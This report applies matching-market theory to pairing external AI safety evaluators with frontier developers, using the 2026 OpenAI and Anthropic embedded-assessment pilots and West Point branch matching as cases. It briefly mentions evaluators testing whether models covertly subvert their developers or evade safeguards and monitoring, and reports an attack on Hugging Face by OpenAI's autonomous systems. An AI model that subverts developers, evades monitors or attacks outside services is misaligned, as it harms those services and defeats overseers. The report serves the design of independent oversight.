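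Even accurate answers are useful only if they stay true. The Army's orders assign an officer to a unit and a location but not to a particular job. When the officer arrives, typically six to nine months after the market closes, the unit can put them in any open role that suits their rank and occupation. The time an officer spent comparing job descriptions may therefore be wasted.

### When one evaluator's knowledge changes another's ranking

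So far this report has assumed that each evaluator knows, or can find out, what a place is worth to it. But evaluators also learn from one another. If a respected biosecurity team avoids a developer, others may wonder what it knows. Chakraborty, Citanna and Ostrovsky (2010), in *Two-sided matching with interdependent values*, describe similar behavior among top law schools, which tend not to hire a new professor until several other schools have made offers.

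In Chakraborty and colleagues' model, each college has some information about the students. In AI evaluation, evaluators would take the place of the colleges and developers the place of the students. Chakraborty and colleagues call a rule stable if participants report their information honestly and don't want to change partners after seeing the result. They prove that such a rule may not exist, and one of their examples is easy to apply to AI evaluation.

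Suppose E1 specialises in deceptive behaviour and E2 in biological risk. X prefers E1, and Y prefers E2. Y's model has one of two problems, and only E2 knows which. E1 thinks the two are equally likely. The table gives the value of each place to each evaluator, where having no place is worth 0.

| Evaluator | X | Y, if its problem is deception | Y, if its problem is biological |
|---|---|---|---|
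| E1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| E2 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

If the problem is deception, E1 should go to Y and E2 to X, which gives both evaluators their first choice. If the problem is biological, E1 and X prefer each other, so E2 gets Y, though it would still rather have X. If the clearinghouse acts on what E2 reports, E2 will say the problem is deception whatever it knows, because E1 will then go to Y and leave X free.

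The clearinghouse can't solve this by ignoring E2. If it always sends E1 to Y, the place is worth 0 to E1 on average, and E1 and X will pair up instead. If it always sends E2 to Y, E2 will refuse when the problem is deception. Leaving Y without an evaluator in that case also fails, because E1 can offer to switch to Y, knowing that Y will accept only if E2 has refused. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that no other rule works here, even one that uses chance.

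Ordinary deferred acceptance also fails in this market. E1 ranks X first, since X is worth more to it than Y on average, and X accepts it. E2 gets Y if the problem is biological and nothing if it is deception. If the clearinghouse publishes the matching, E1 will see an empty place at Y, infer that the problem is deception and try to move there. E2 can exploit this by leaving Y off its list when the problem is biological. E1 would then move to Y by mistake, leaving X free for E2. The theorem assumes that nobody changes partners after the match, so it does not rule out this trick.

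Publishing less helps in one case, when all the developers rank the evaluators in the same order. A stable rule then exists as long as each evaluator learns only its own assignment. The top-ranked evaluator gets its favourite place based on its own information. The next gets its favourite of the remaining places, taking account of what the first one got, and so on down the order. No evaluator's place depends on information from anyone ranked lower, so no evaluator can gain by misleading those above it.

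If everyone sees the whole matching, even a common order may not be enough. Suppose one developer looks promising to both evaluators. If the rule gives it to the more popular evaluator, the less popular one has reason to hide what it knows. If the rule gives it to the less popular evaluator, the more popular one will see this and try to take its place.

This kind of secrecy seems unlikely in AI evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly named their outside evaluators, and the public can't judge a report without knowing who tested the model. Chakraborty and colleagues also constructed a case in which a stable rule survives full publication, so the result does not mean that every such market will fail. But the clearinghouse could not promise stability in advance.

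### Misranking when honesty is safe

People also submit false rankings when they have nothing to gain. In 2014 Israeli universities began using a form of deferred acceptance to admit graduate students in psychology. Applicants ranked funded and unfunded places on the same programme separately. Funding was prestigious and came with no obligations, and the organisers repeatedly told applicants that honest ranking was safe. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place on a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

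These applicants were well educated and had a lot at stake. Applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely as others to make this mistake. They may have thought funding was out of reach and not worth asking for, or that asking would hurt their chances, but neither is a good reason under deferred acceptance.

American medical students do something similar. *Suboptimal behavior in strategy-proof mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2018) presents evidence that some of them try futile strategies in the residency match. In its survey, as Hassidim and colleagues report, 17% of 579 students said they had not submitted their true order of preference, though only 5% gave strategy as the reason. The others cited reasons such as family or location, or said they had made a mistake. To avoid relying on self-reports, Rees-Jones and Skowronek's *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation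 in the Residency Match* gave 1,714 students a similar task for money just after the real match, and found that 23% misranked.

In AI evaluation, small and new organisations would be the most likely to leave a famous developer off their lists because they expected a rejection. Often this would make no difference, since the developer would have rejected them anyway. Experience may not correct the habit, because an evaluator that never lists a developer will not find out that the developer would have accepted it.

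Part of the trouble is that honesty under deferred acceptance is not *obviously* best in the sense described earlier, a standard that the economist Shengwu Li proposed and called obvious strategyproofness. Suppose E3 prefers X, then Y, then Z, and knows nothing about the other rankings. Lying can look attractive because E3 might get Z if it ranks honestly and Y if it lists Y first. To see that honesty is better, E3 has to work out that whenever listing Y first would get it Y, an honest list would get it either X or Y.

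Taking turns is much easier to understand. If E3's turn comes when Y and Z are left, it gets Y by choosing Y, and any other choice is worse. But this advantage depends on E3 making the choice when its turn comes. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory experiment by Li in which people submitted full lists in advance and a computer took their turns for them. Nearly 30% of the lists were false, and telling people that they would probably choose late made them more likely to submit a false one.

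A clearinghouse designed to produce a stable matching could still ask simpler questions. In *The Iterative Deferred Acceptance Mechanism*, Bó and Hakimov describe a procedure inspired by university admissions in Brazil and China. Each student chooses one college from a set instead of ranking them all. If that college can no longer accept the student, they choose again from the colleges that would tentatively accept them.

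With only a few dozen evaluator teams, a clearinghouse could run this over a week or two. E1 would have less research to do, because it would have to investigate Y only if Y became a real option. But developers would have to submit their rankings before the first round. Otherwise, they could see which evaluators chose them early and reward those evaluators.

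## OpenAI's 2026 embedded assessments: access decided after selection

Evaluators can only rank places as developers describe them, however simple a clearinghouse makes its questions. In September 2026, AI companies began promising evaluators places with access like an employee's. By early December, one of the evaluators OpenAI had chosen was publicly complaining that it was getting far less access than it had expected.

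### From the pledges to the dispute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), covered training processes as well as finished models. He compared it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. According to NPR, this followed alarm over an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems.

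"Employee-like" access could mean many things, because employees have different levels of access. The open letter the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September was more specific. Its signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments inside the company, including private conversations with relevant employees. They also asked companies to admit several evaluation organisations, let them speak freely to the board and limit non-disclosure agreements. They cited AEF-1, the forum's operating terms, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce had begun to use, as one example of how to standardise such conditions.

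Other proposals soon followed. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a research paper dated 21 September, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The evaluator Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

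On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what OpenAI said each would do:

- **Apollo Research** would investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date. OpenAI had also preliminarily agreed to a METR assessment of its monitoring.
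- **Transluce** would review OpenAI's own tests of model alignment.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, would help monitor and debug training. Its findings would go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it would publish some of them.

The dispute with Apollo became public less than three weeks later. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" OpenAI had intended to give, and said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

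Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages, and Apollo had planned one report on training and another on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI might therefore have meant to begin with training and widen the access later. But Meinke said that OpenAI regarded the training access as the full scope. Even for the first stage, OpenAI had announced access to several models, including unreleased ones, along with monitoring systems and records of behaviour they had flagged, so one part of one model's training would be a small share of what it had announced.

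Apollo was supposed to assess four claims: that training had not encouraged models to subvert their developers, that strong tests did not provoke subversion, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any subversion. Access to one part of one model's training would be directly relevant to only the first claim. Nightingale, an AI safety research group, wrote in a memo that the access offered was not enough to assess the claims.

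The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI narrowed its offer or Apollo expected more than was offered. Either way, well after OpenAI announced Apollo as an assessor, the two were still arguing about what Apollo could see.

### What the evaluators agreed to

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement, sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The table compares them with the terms of Apollo's pilot and METR's work at Anthropic.

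| | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six weeks from early December | Four months | "Ongoing" in Amodei's pledge |
| Access | A few models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | As announced, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | "Employee-like", including internal tools |
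| What the developer may redact | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Any non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether the developer made any, and whether findings depended on them |

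Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI also approves each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details.

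The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. As Apollo argued in September, some of the worst failures could happen during internal use, so the public may learn least about the most important models. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive all the findings unredacted. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee. The committee is independent of management but is still part of the organisation being assessed.

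The main restrictions on Apollo concern conversations. According to NPR, OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so a worried employee who isn't on the list can't confide in Apollo. To publish what an approved employee says, Apollo needs either a formal statement from OpenAI or its own independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal.

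These terms are still better than OpenAI's standard ones a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contract terms were also confidential, so a tester that disliked them could not have warned others without permission. OpenAI offered all its testers compensation, which some declined.

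Anthropic seems to give METR more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic pays Accenture, unlike some of its other evaluators, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

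METR's first results suggest that the power to veto conclusions is quite different from the power to control evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a statement that a company with a veto might well have removed.

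In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. An evaluator choosing between developers would therefore have to value access and freedom to publish separately, because it may learn a great deal at one company but be able to tell the public little of it.

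### Reasons for the limits, and objections

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That protects its business, but people who think AI is advancing too fast would also want to limit the spread of such information. In its October announcement, Anthropic also mentioned information that malicious actors could use. Security is a weaker reason to keep evaluators away from internal systems altogether because, as GovAI argues, working on site allows deeper access under stronger controls.

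OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. OpenAI is partly right about standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. A short pilot is a sensible way to try out methods when nobody knows which ones work. But standards for the terms of access did exist, including AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of this pilot.

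The lack of methods also makes redaction a bigger problem for readers. In financial auditing, readers can rely on a short opinion because they know roughly what the auditor checked. Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who sees only METR's conclusion can't judge whether another interpretation was more convincing.

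Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR that only two of the four assessors at OpenAI seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Mowshowitz was pleased that the pilots were happening at all and that the partners were credible, but concluded that the pilots fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce likewise says that the access in its own pilot is not comparable to an employee's.

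Gyges also objects to Anthropic's arrangement, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote this a month before the METR team moved in, so the criticism is of the plan rather than the work. But when a developer can withdraw wide access at will, an evaluator still has to estimate how long it will last.

### What deferred acceptance would have changed

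A match would have stopped OpenAI from choosing its evaluators by invitation, but that may not have been the main problem. Mowshowitz's complaint is about access, and he calls the organisations four good picks. He has doubts about Goodfire, though, because its assignment looks to him like contract work, and he mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. The forum's letter would exclude evaluators with other significant commercial business with the developer. A clearinghouse could apply such a rule when deciding who may enter the match.

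Deferred acceptance might have changed which teams were matched to OpenAI, but Apollo would not have learned from the match how many models it could examine.

Suppose a place at X is worth 10 to an evaluator if X gives the access it promised and 4 if X narrows it. A place at Y is worth 7 for certain. If X keeps its promises, the evaluator should rank X first. But if the evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that X will narrow access, the place at X is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 on average, so it should rank Y first.

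At those odds the evaluator prefers Y, so ranking Y first is honest. It can't do better with any other list as long as its ranking doesn't affect whether X narrows the access. If the chance of narrowing is q, X is worth 10 − 6q, and the evaluator should rank X first whenever q is below one-half.

So the evaluator no longer has to guess how its rivals will rank the developers, but it has to guess whether X will keep its word. Its ranking doesn't show whether it put X second because it disliked the terms or because it doubted X would honor them.

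X also gains in the match by promising more access than it intends to give. Suppose two evaluators, E1 and E2, both value the places as above. Both developers prefer E1, perhaps because the public respects its name more. X intends to narrow the access whatever happens.

| What X says about its access | X gets | Y gets | Real value to E1 | Real value to E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | E2 | E1 | 7 | 4 |
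| The full promise, which both evaluators believe | E1 | E2 | 4 | 7 |

If X tells the truth, both evaluators propose to Y, which keeps E1. If they believe the promise, both propose to X, which keeps E1. Both developers prefer E1, so it gets its first choice, which is now the worse place. X gains E1's name without giving it enough access to find much, and does so without misstating its ranking or withholding a place. Y, which described its place accurately, loses the evaluator it preferred.

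X's promise works as long as both evaluators think X will probably keep it, even if they don't fully trust X.

When evaluators become more suspicious, honest developers suffer too. Suppose W offers the same access as X and would provide it. If evaluators can't tell W from X, they will apply the same 60% to both and rank W below Y, even though W's place is the best of the three. To avoid this, W would need to commit to its offer in a way that X would not want to copy.

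A developer could also narrow access for only some evaluators. Suppose a regulator has written X's ranking and put S, a strict evaluator, above L, a lenient one. Y would accept either. Evaluators have come to expect X to narrow access for strict teams 60% of the time and for lenient teams 10% of the time. X is then worth 6.4 to S and 9.4 to L, while Y is worth 7 to both. S proposes to Y, L proposes to X, and X accepts L. The regulator's ranking of S above L has no effect because S never proposes to X.

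Nobody has shown that a developer treats strict evaluators this way, but the example shows a weakness in regulator-written rankings, which would otherwise do a lot to stop developers from favouring lenient evaluators. A developer that controls access can influence who applies, so it may not need to control the ranking.

### Reputation and refused requests

Evaluators may rank a developer lower in the next match if it breaks its promises. If they all come to expect X to narrow its access, they will value its place at 4 and rank Y first. But this threat depends on evaluators having a better alternative. If Y were worth only 3, they would still rank X first, even if they were sure that it would break its promise.

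The leading developers may well be in that position, since evaluators most want to test their models. Apollo accepted the pilot even though, according to EconoTimes, it had said that the terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. An evaluator may reasonably decide that some access to an important model is better than none, and when most evaluators do, a developer risks little by disappointing them.

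Reputation also works only if other evaluators hear about a broken promise and believe the complaint. They heard about Apollo's complaint quickly, partly because OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could discuss its conditions. But OpenAI disputes the complaint, and words such as "selected" and "initial" make it hard for outsiders to judge. A more timid evaluator might have said nothing, particularly if it hoped to evaluate the next model. A lack of public complaints may therefore mean that a developer kept its promises or that its evaluators are afraid to complain.

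Transluce's plan to publish every refused request should help, because it will produce a record even if relations with OpenAI stay friendly. It also gives OpenAI a little more reason to grant a request when it is made, since any refusal will appear in the report.

A simple count of refusals could mislead, though, because a company that grants nine small requests and refuses the one that matters will look good. An evaluator also can't ask for a document it has never heard of, and part of Von Arx's complaint about the limits on Slack and approved employees is that they hide what there is to ask for. If a request concerns something secret, the developer may redact the request's description too. A common form for recording access would make developers easier to compare, and AEF-1 could be the basis for one.

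Even a good record would take time to build. OpenAI's first round had only four pilots, all with different subjects and terms. If X narrowed access in two of them, an evaluator couldn't tell whether its own chance of the same was 20% or 80%. Developers also change quickly, and one under pressure before a launch may behave differently than it did six months earlier.

### The right to withdraw

Transluce's published terms provide for escalation but don't mention a right to withdraw. An unpaid nonprofit can presumably stop work if it is unhappy, but its options after that matter more.

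Suppose the evaluator can leave X if X narrows the access, and take the place at Y, still worth 7. X's place is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2, so the evaluator should rank X first after all. But by the time it leaves, it will have lost some weeks, and Y may have begun work with someone else. If the alternative is worth less than 4 by then, the evaluator will stay at X and the right to withdraw is useless. With these numbers, the evaluator should rank X above Y only if the alternative would be worth more than 5.

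A six-week pilot leaves little time to find and resolve a gap in access. Transluce might need two or three weeks to discover that a missing record was important, and OpenAI's executives or the committee might then need more time to consider its complaint. Very few alternatives would be worth moving to for the time that remained.

Moving may also hurt another evaluator. In the two-evaluator example, if E1 left X, Y would drop E2 and take E1. E2 would then have to move to X, where its place would be worth 4 instead of 7. The result would be the same as if X had told the truth at the start, except that both evaluators would have lost time. A clearinghouse could protect E2 by keeping Y's place closed, but E1 would then have nowhere to go. It could also reserve a few places for evaluators that withdraw, but those places would go unused whenever developers kept their promises.

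It is also unclear whether X would mind evaluators having a right to withdraw. They could then safely rank X first even if they doubted its promise, so X would attract more of them than before. The threat of E1 leaving might make X keep its word if it wants E1's name on a finished report, but if X would be just as happy with an empty place, E1's departure would simply free it from the promise.

E1 could make its departure hurt X more by saying publicly why it left. Terms like Apollo's, which let an evaluator explain the conditions and limits of its work, would help only if they still applied after the evaluator left. The clearinghouse could require every developer to accept terms that do, and could ask someone outside the company to decide whether the access matched the original description.

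To make that judgement, it would need a description more precise than "selected models". A clearinghouse could have developers list the models, records and staff before anyone submits a ranking, much as the US Army writes certain terms into the match that assigns West Point cadets to its branches. But an evaluator often discovers what it needs only after it starts work, so a complete list is impossible, and the developer or someone else would still have to decide on unforeseen requests.

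## West Point branch assignment: terms written into the match

If developers had to state their access terms in advance, evaluators could rank the terms and the developer together. The US Army began matching cadets in a similar way in autumn 2020. A West Point cadet ranks combinations of a branch, such as infantry or aviation, and the number of years she would have to serve.

### Three more years for a better chance

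West Point assigns about 1,000 graduating cadets a year to 17 or 18 branches. For decades it did this by merit alone. Until the late 1970s, the cadets gathered in an auditorium and took turns, from the best performer down, choosing a branch that still had room.

In 2006, worried that too many junior officers were leaving, the Army let cadets volunteer to serve three years beyond the five they already owed in exchange for higher priority in a particular branch. Cadets ranked the branches and separately marked the ones where they would serve longer. Volunteers moved ahead of non-volunteers for the last quarter of a branch's positions, and those who got one of these positions owed the extra years.

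Suppose a branch has one ordinary position and two flexible ones, and its only applicants are Adams, Baker and Clark, in that order of merit. Adams gets the ordinary position. Baker gets a flexible position and owes eight years because she volunteered. Clark, who did not volunteer, gets the other flexible position and owes five years. Baker would also have owed five years if she had not volunteered.

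The form also left out information that the Army needed. A cadet might prefer aviation to infantry for the same length of service, but prefer five years in infantry to eight in aviation. As Sönmez explained in *Cadet-Branch Matching* (2014), the algorithm considered a cadet for positions with longer service at one branch before she could apply for positions with shorter service at the next. In effect, the Army assumed that every cadet cared about the branch first and the length of service second. An AI clearinghouse would make the same mistake if it asked evaluators to rank developers and then mark the levels of access they would accept. An evaluator may well prefer its second-choice developer with access to internal logs to its first choice without it.

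Sönmez and Switzer (2013), in *Matching With (Branch-of-Choice) Contracts at the United States Military Academy*, proposed that cadets rank combinations of branch and length of service. Their rule was strategyproof, and it fixed another flaw in the 2006 rule, under which a cadet could end up worse off by rising on the merit list. The Army declined because it thought the longer form was too complicated and the failures it could see were rare enough to correct by hand. It missed other failures because it had never asked cadets for the preferences that would have revealed them.

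### Deferred acceptance with the price set afterwards

For the class of 2020, the Army switched to deferred acceptance, with cadets proposing. To give branches more say, it had them sort cadets into three tiers by suitability and rank them by merit within each tier. But the Army kept the old form and decided who owed extra years only after assigning branches.

Volunteering for extra service now moved a cadet ahead of others in her tier for every position in a branch. But the Army required the extra service from at most a quarter of the cadets who got in, starting with the lowest-ranked volunteers. If 100 cadets joined a branch and 50 of them had volunteered, the top 25 volunteers got the priority without owing extra service. Cadets therefore had to guess how many volunteers would rank below them. The Army ran a practice match and gave them six days to revise their forms, which in one cadet's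 words "just created chaos".

Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021), in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design*, counted the failures in the Army's records:

| Cadets affected | 2006 rule, yearly average for the classes of 2014–2019 | 2020 rule, class of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Owed extra years only because they had volunteered | 22 | 85 |
| Visibly did worse than a cadet ranked below them | 20 | 75 |
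| Volunteering won a position without extra years | Impossible | 18 |

The Army could not fix the 18 cases in the last row by cancelling someone's extra years, because the wrong cadets had got the positions. The table probably understates the difference between the rules, since many cadets in the class of 2020 were already ranking strategically. When the researchers ran both rules on rankings from the class of 2021, who had no reason to lie, 21 cadets were given extra years needlessly under the 2006 rule and 146 under the 2020 rule.

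Cadets gamed the match more after the Army adopted deferred acceptance. The algorithm's guarantee to proposers did not apply, partly because what a cadet put on her own form changed how the branches ranked her. The Army also waited until after the match to decide some of what she cared about, as OpenAI did with some of its assessors' access in 2026.

### The rule the Army adopted

The trouble in 2020 led the Army to reconsider the longer form, on which cadets rank branches and lengths of service together. In a survey, half of cadets preferred this form and 21% preferred the old one. *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process* (Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez, 2024) describes the rule its authors then designed with the Army. Each branch first fills its ordinary positions from the cadets who offer five years, in its usual order. It then fills its flexible positions, where an offer of eight years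 counts for more. Volunteers for eight years in the top two tiers go ahead of all non-volunteers, while those in the bottom tier go ahead only of non-volunteers in that tier.

The researchers proved that no other rule meets all five of the Army's requirements:

- Honest ranking is always safe.
- Nobody gets an assignment they find unacceptable.
- No position stays empty while an unassigned cadet would take it for five years.
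- No cadet envies the assignment of someone the branch ranks lower.
- Extra years count for as much as Army policy says they should.

Of the 994 cadets in the class of 2021, 272 ranked their favourite branch with eight years' service immediately after the same branch with five. Another 36, under 4% of the class, ranked the eight-year option third or lower, which the old form did not allow. The share doing so would probably be higher among evaluators, since poor access can make a place nearly worthless.

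Honest rankings also helped the Army see what a rule change would do. When it raised the limit on flexible positions from 25% to 35% of each branch, the number of cadets serving extra years, based on the 2021 rankings, increased from 57 to 68. An AI clearinghouse could similarly learn how much access evaluators would give up to work at a particular company.

### What evaluators would rank

The new rule applies the model in *Matching with Contracts* (Hatfield and Milgrom, 2005), where proposers rank contracts instead of partners. For AI evaluation, a contract would name an evaluator, a developer's model and the access terms. E1 might rank "X for six weeks with logs" first, "Y for four weeks with logs" second and "X for one week without logs" third.

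The developer has a *choice rule*, which says which contracts it would accept from any set of offers. The matching algorithm, the *cumulative offer process*, works like this:

1. An evaluator with no contract on hold offers its favourite contract among those it has not yet offered.
2. The developer adds this to all the offers it has ever received, including those it turned down. It applies its choice rule to the whole collection and holds the contracts it picks.
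3. Steps 1 and 2 repeat until every evaluator has a contract on hold or has no acceptable ones left to offer. The contracts on hold then become final.

If each evaluator-developer pair can sign only one kind of contract, and each developer ranks evaluators and takes the best it has room for, the procedure is ordinary deferred acceptance.

Suppose X and Y have one place each. X will give either full or limited access, and Y gives only full access.

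| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | X, full | Y | X, limited | – |
| E2 | X, full | X, limited | Y | – |
| X | E1, limited | E2, limited | E1, full | E2, full |
| Y | E1 | E2 | – | – |

E1 offers X a contract with full access, and X holds it. E2 offers the same terms, and X rejects E2 because it prefers E1. E2 then offers to accept limited access. X prefers this to E1 with full access, so it drops E1, which goes to Y. Neither evaluator could have done better by lying.

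But E2 has won the place at X by agreeing to see less. The Army wanted more years of service, so it had cadets outbid each other. In AI evaluation, the same competition would reward the team that asked for the weakest access. If X's place came only with full access, E1 would get it and E2 would go to Y. E2 would like that less, but both developers would get a proper evaluation.

A clearinghouse that wrote terms into the match would therefore need a minimum standard for the important ones. It could still let evaluators choose between packages that are about equally burdensome for the developer, such as one with an extra week and one with more staff interviews. It should then forbid developers from favouring evaluators based on which package they choose.

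### Two conditions on a developer's choices

Hatfield and Milgrom proved that honesty is the proposers' best policy if every receiver's choice rule meets two conditions. Under the first, *substitutes*, a developer that rejects a contract from one set of offers also rejects it from any larger set. Under the second, the *law of aggregate demand*, extra offers never lead a developer to accept fewer contracts. (There is also a milder technical requirement, that taking away an offer the developer would have rejected anyway doesn't change its choice.)

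A developer could easily break the first condition. Suppose X wants E1 only if it also gets E2, because E1's tests rely on tools that E2 builds. E1 applies to X before E2 does, so X rejects it and E1 goes to Y. When E2 then applies, X wants them both and accepts E1's old offer from the collection. The process has now assigned E1 to two developers.

The next example breaks only the second condition. X would rather have E3 alone than E1 and E2 together, but it prefers that pair to either one alone. Perhaps E3 is a large consultancy whose team would take up all the desks and support staff that X has set aside. Y has one place and ranks E1, E2, E3. E1 prefers X to Y, while E2 and E3 prefer Y to X. If everyone is honest:

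1. E1 applies to X, and E2 and E3 apply to Y. Y holds E2 and rejects E3.
2. E3 applies to X, which drops E1 to take E3 alone.
3. E1 applies to Y, which drops E2.
4. E2 applies to X, which prefers to keep E3 alone.

E2 ends up unmatched. If it lies and lists X first, X takes E1 and E2, and Y takes E3. E2 then gets its second choice, and E1 and E3 get their first choices.

Reporting honestly hurts E2 because E2's application to Y sends E3 to X, where E3's arrival closes a place. If X had two ordinary places and ranked E3, E1, E2, it would hold both E3 and E1 after step 2. E1 would then never apply to Y, and E2 would keep its first choice.

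X did not need bad motives to cause this problem. A clearinghouse could cause it just by measuring a developer's capacity in desks or computing power instead of teams, because one large team could then displace two small ones.

### Weaker conditions, and a simpler form

West Point's branches violate the substitutes condition. Suppose a branch has one ordinary position and one flexible one, and Baker offers to serve either five years or eight. The branch accepts the five-year offer and rejects the eight-year one. If Adams, who ranks higher, also offers five years, she gets the ordinary position, and the branch now accepts the eight-year offer it had rejected from Baker. The violation does no harm, because in the actual process Baker would not offer eight years until the branch had rejected his offer of five.

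Theorists have since found weaker conditions that allow for such cases, including Hatfield and Kojima's *unilateral substitutes*. This condition applies the original test only when a contract is its proposer's sole offer to that receiver. Sönmez notes that West Point's branches satisfy this condition and that, together with the law of aggregate demand, it makes it safe for proposers to report their preferences honestly.

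*Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism* (Hirata and Kasuya, 2026) compares the main alternative conditions. Strong observable substitutability is the weakest of them that still protects honesty when combined with the law of aggregate demand. It considers only collections of offers that could arise while the process runs. If one such collection contains another, the developer must reject from the larger everything it rejects from the smaller. Hirata and Kasuya also prove that if honesty is best for each proposer under this condition, no group of proposers can make every member better off by lying.

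Checking only what happens within a single run isn't enough to make honest ranking safe, even with the law of aggregate demand. Some other weak conditions guarantee a stable matching but don't make honest ranking safe, so a clearinghouse can't assume that evaluators should rank honestly just because its process always produces a stable matching. *Matching with Generalized Lexicographic Choice Rules* (2020) describes a weaker version of the law of aggregate demand that also covers only offers that could arise during the process.

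A clearinghouse could avoid testing for any of these conditions by restricting what developers can put on their forms. Kominers and Sönmez showed in *Designing for Diversity in Matching* that if receivers fill their places one at a time, with a separate ranking for each place, the cumulative offer process is strategyproof even when the substitutes condition fails. On such a form, X could reserve one place mainly for specialists in biological risk and another mainly for specialists in deception, but it could not ask for E3 alone in preference to E1 and E2.

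### Which terms a contract could settle

The Army had to write down only one term, with two possible values. Access to a frontier model has many more parts, and some are easier to specify than others:

| Term | What a contract could say | What would remain hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Thirty working days, starting when every login works | Whether slow answers wasted some of them |
| Models | Named checkpoints, plus any model that staff use during the assessment | Whether the company has a model it hasn't mentioned |
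| Records | All monitoring alerts from the past three months | Whether the logs are complete |
| Staff interviews | Twenty hours with people in named roles, without managers present | Whether staff feel free to talk |
| Publication | Release within 60 days, with redactions only for listed reasons | Whether a redaction fits one of those reasons |

Days of access and interview hours are the easiest terms to check. Model versions are harder, because an evaluator may not be able to tell whether it received the checkpoint that the company's engineers use. Publication rights are easy to write down but hard to apply, because the developer decides what to redact after seeing the findings, when it has the most reason to interpret its redaction rights broadly. Someone else would have to see the full report to judge whether the developer had redacted too much.

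Ranking every combination would be impractical. A cadet in the class of 2021 had 36 contracts to rank, from 18 branches and two lengths of service. If five developers each offered two versions of every term in the table, an evaluator would have 160 to rank. Three standard packages per developer would reduce this to 15, but some evaluators would then have to accept access they didn't need in place of access they did.

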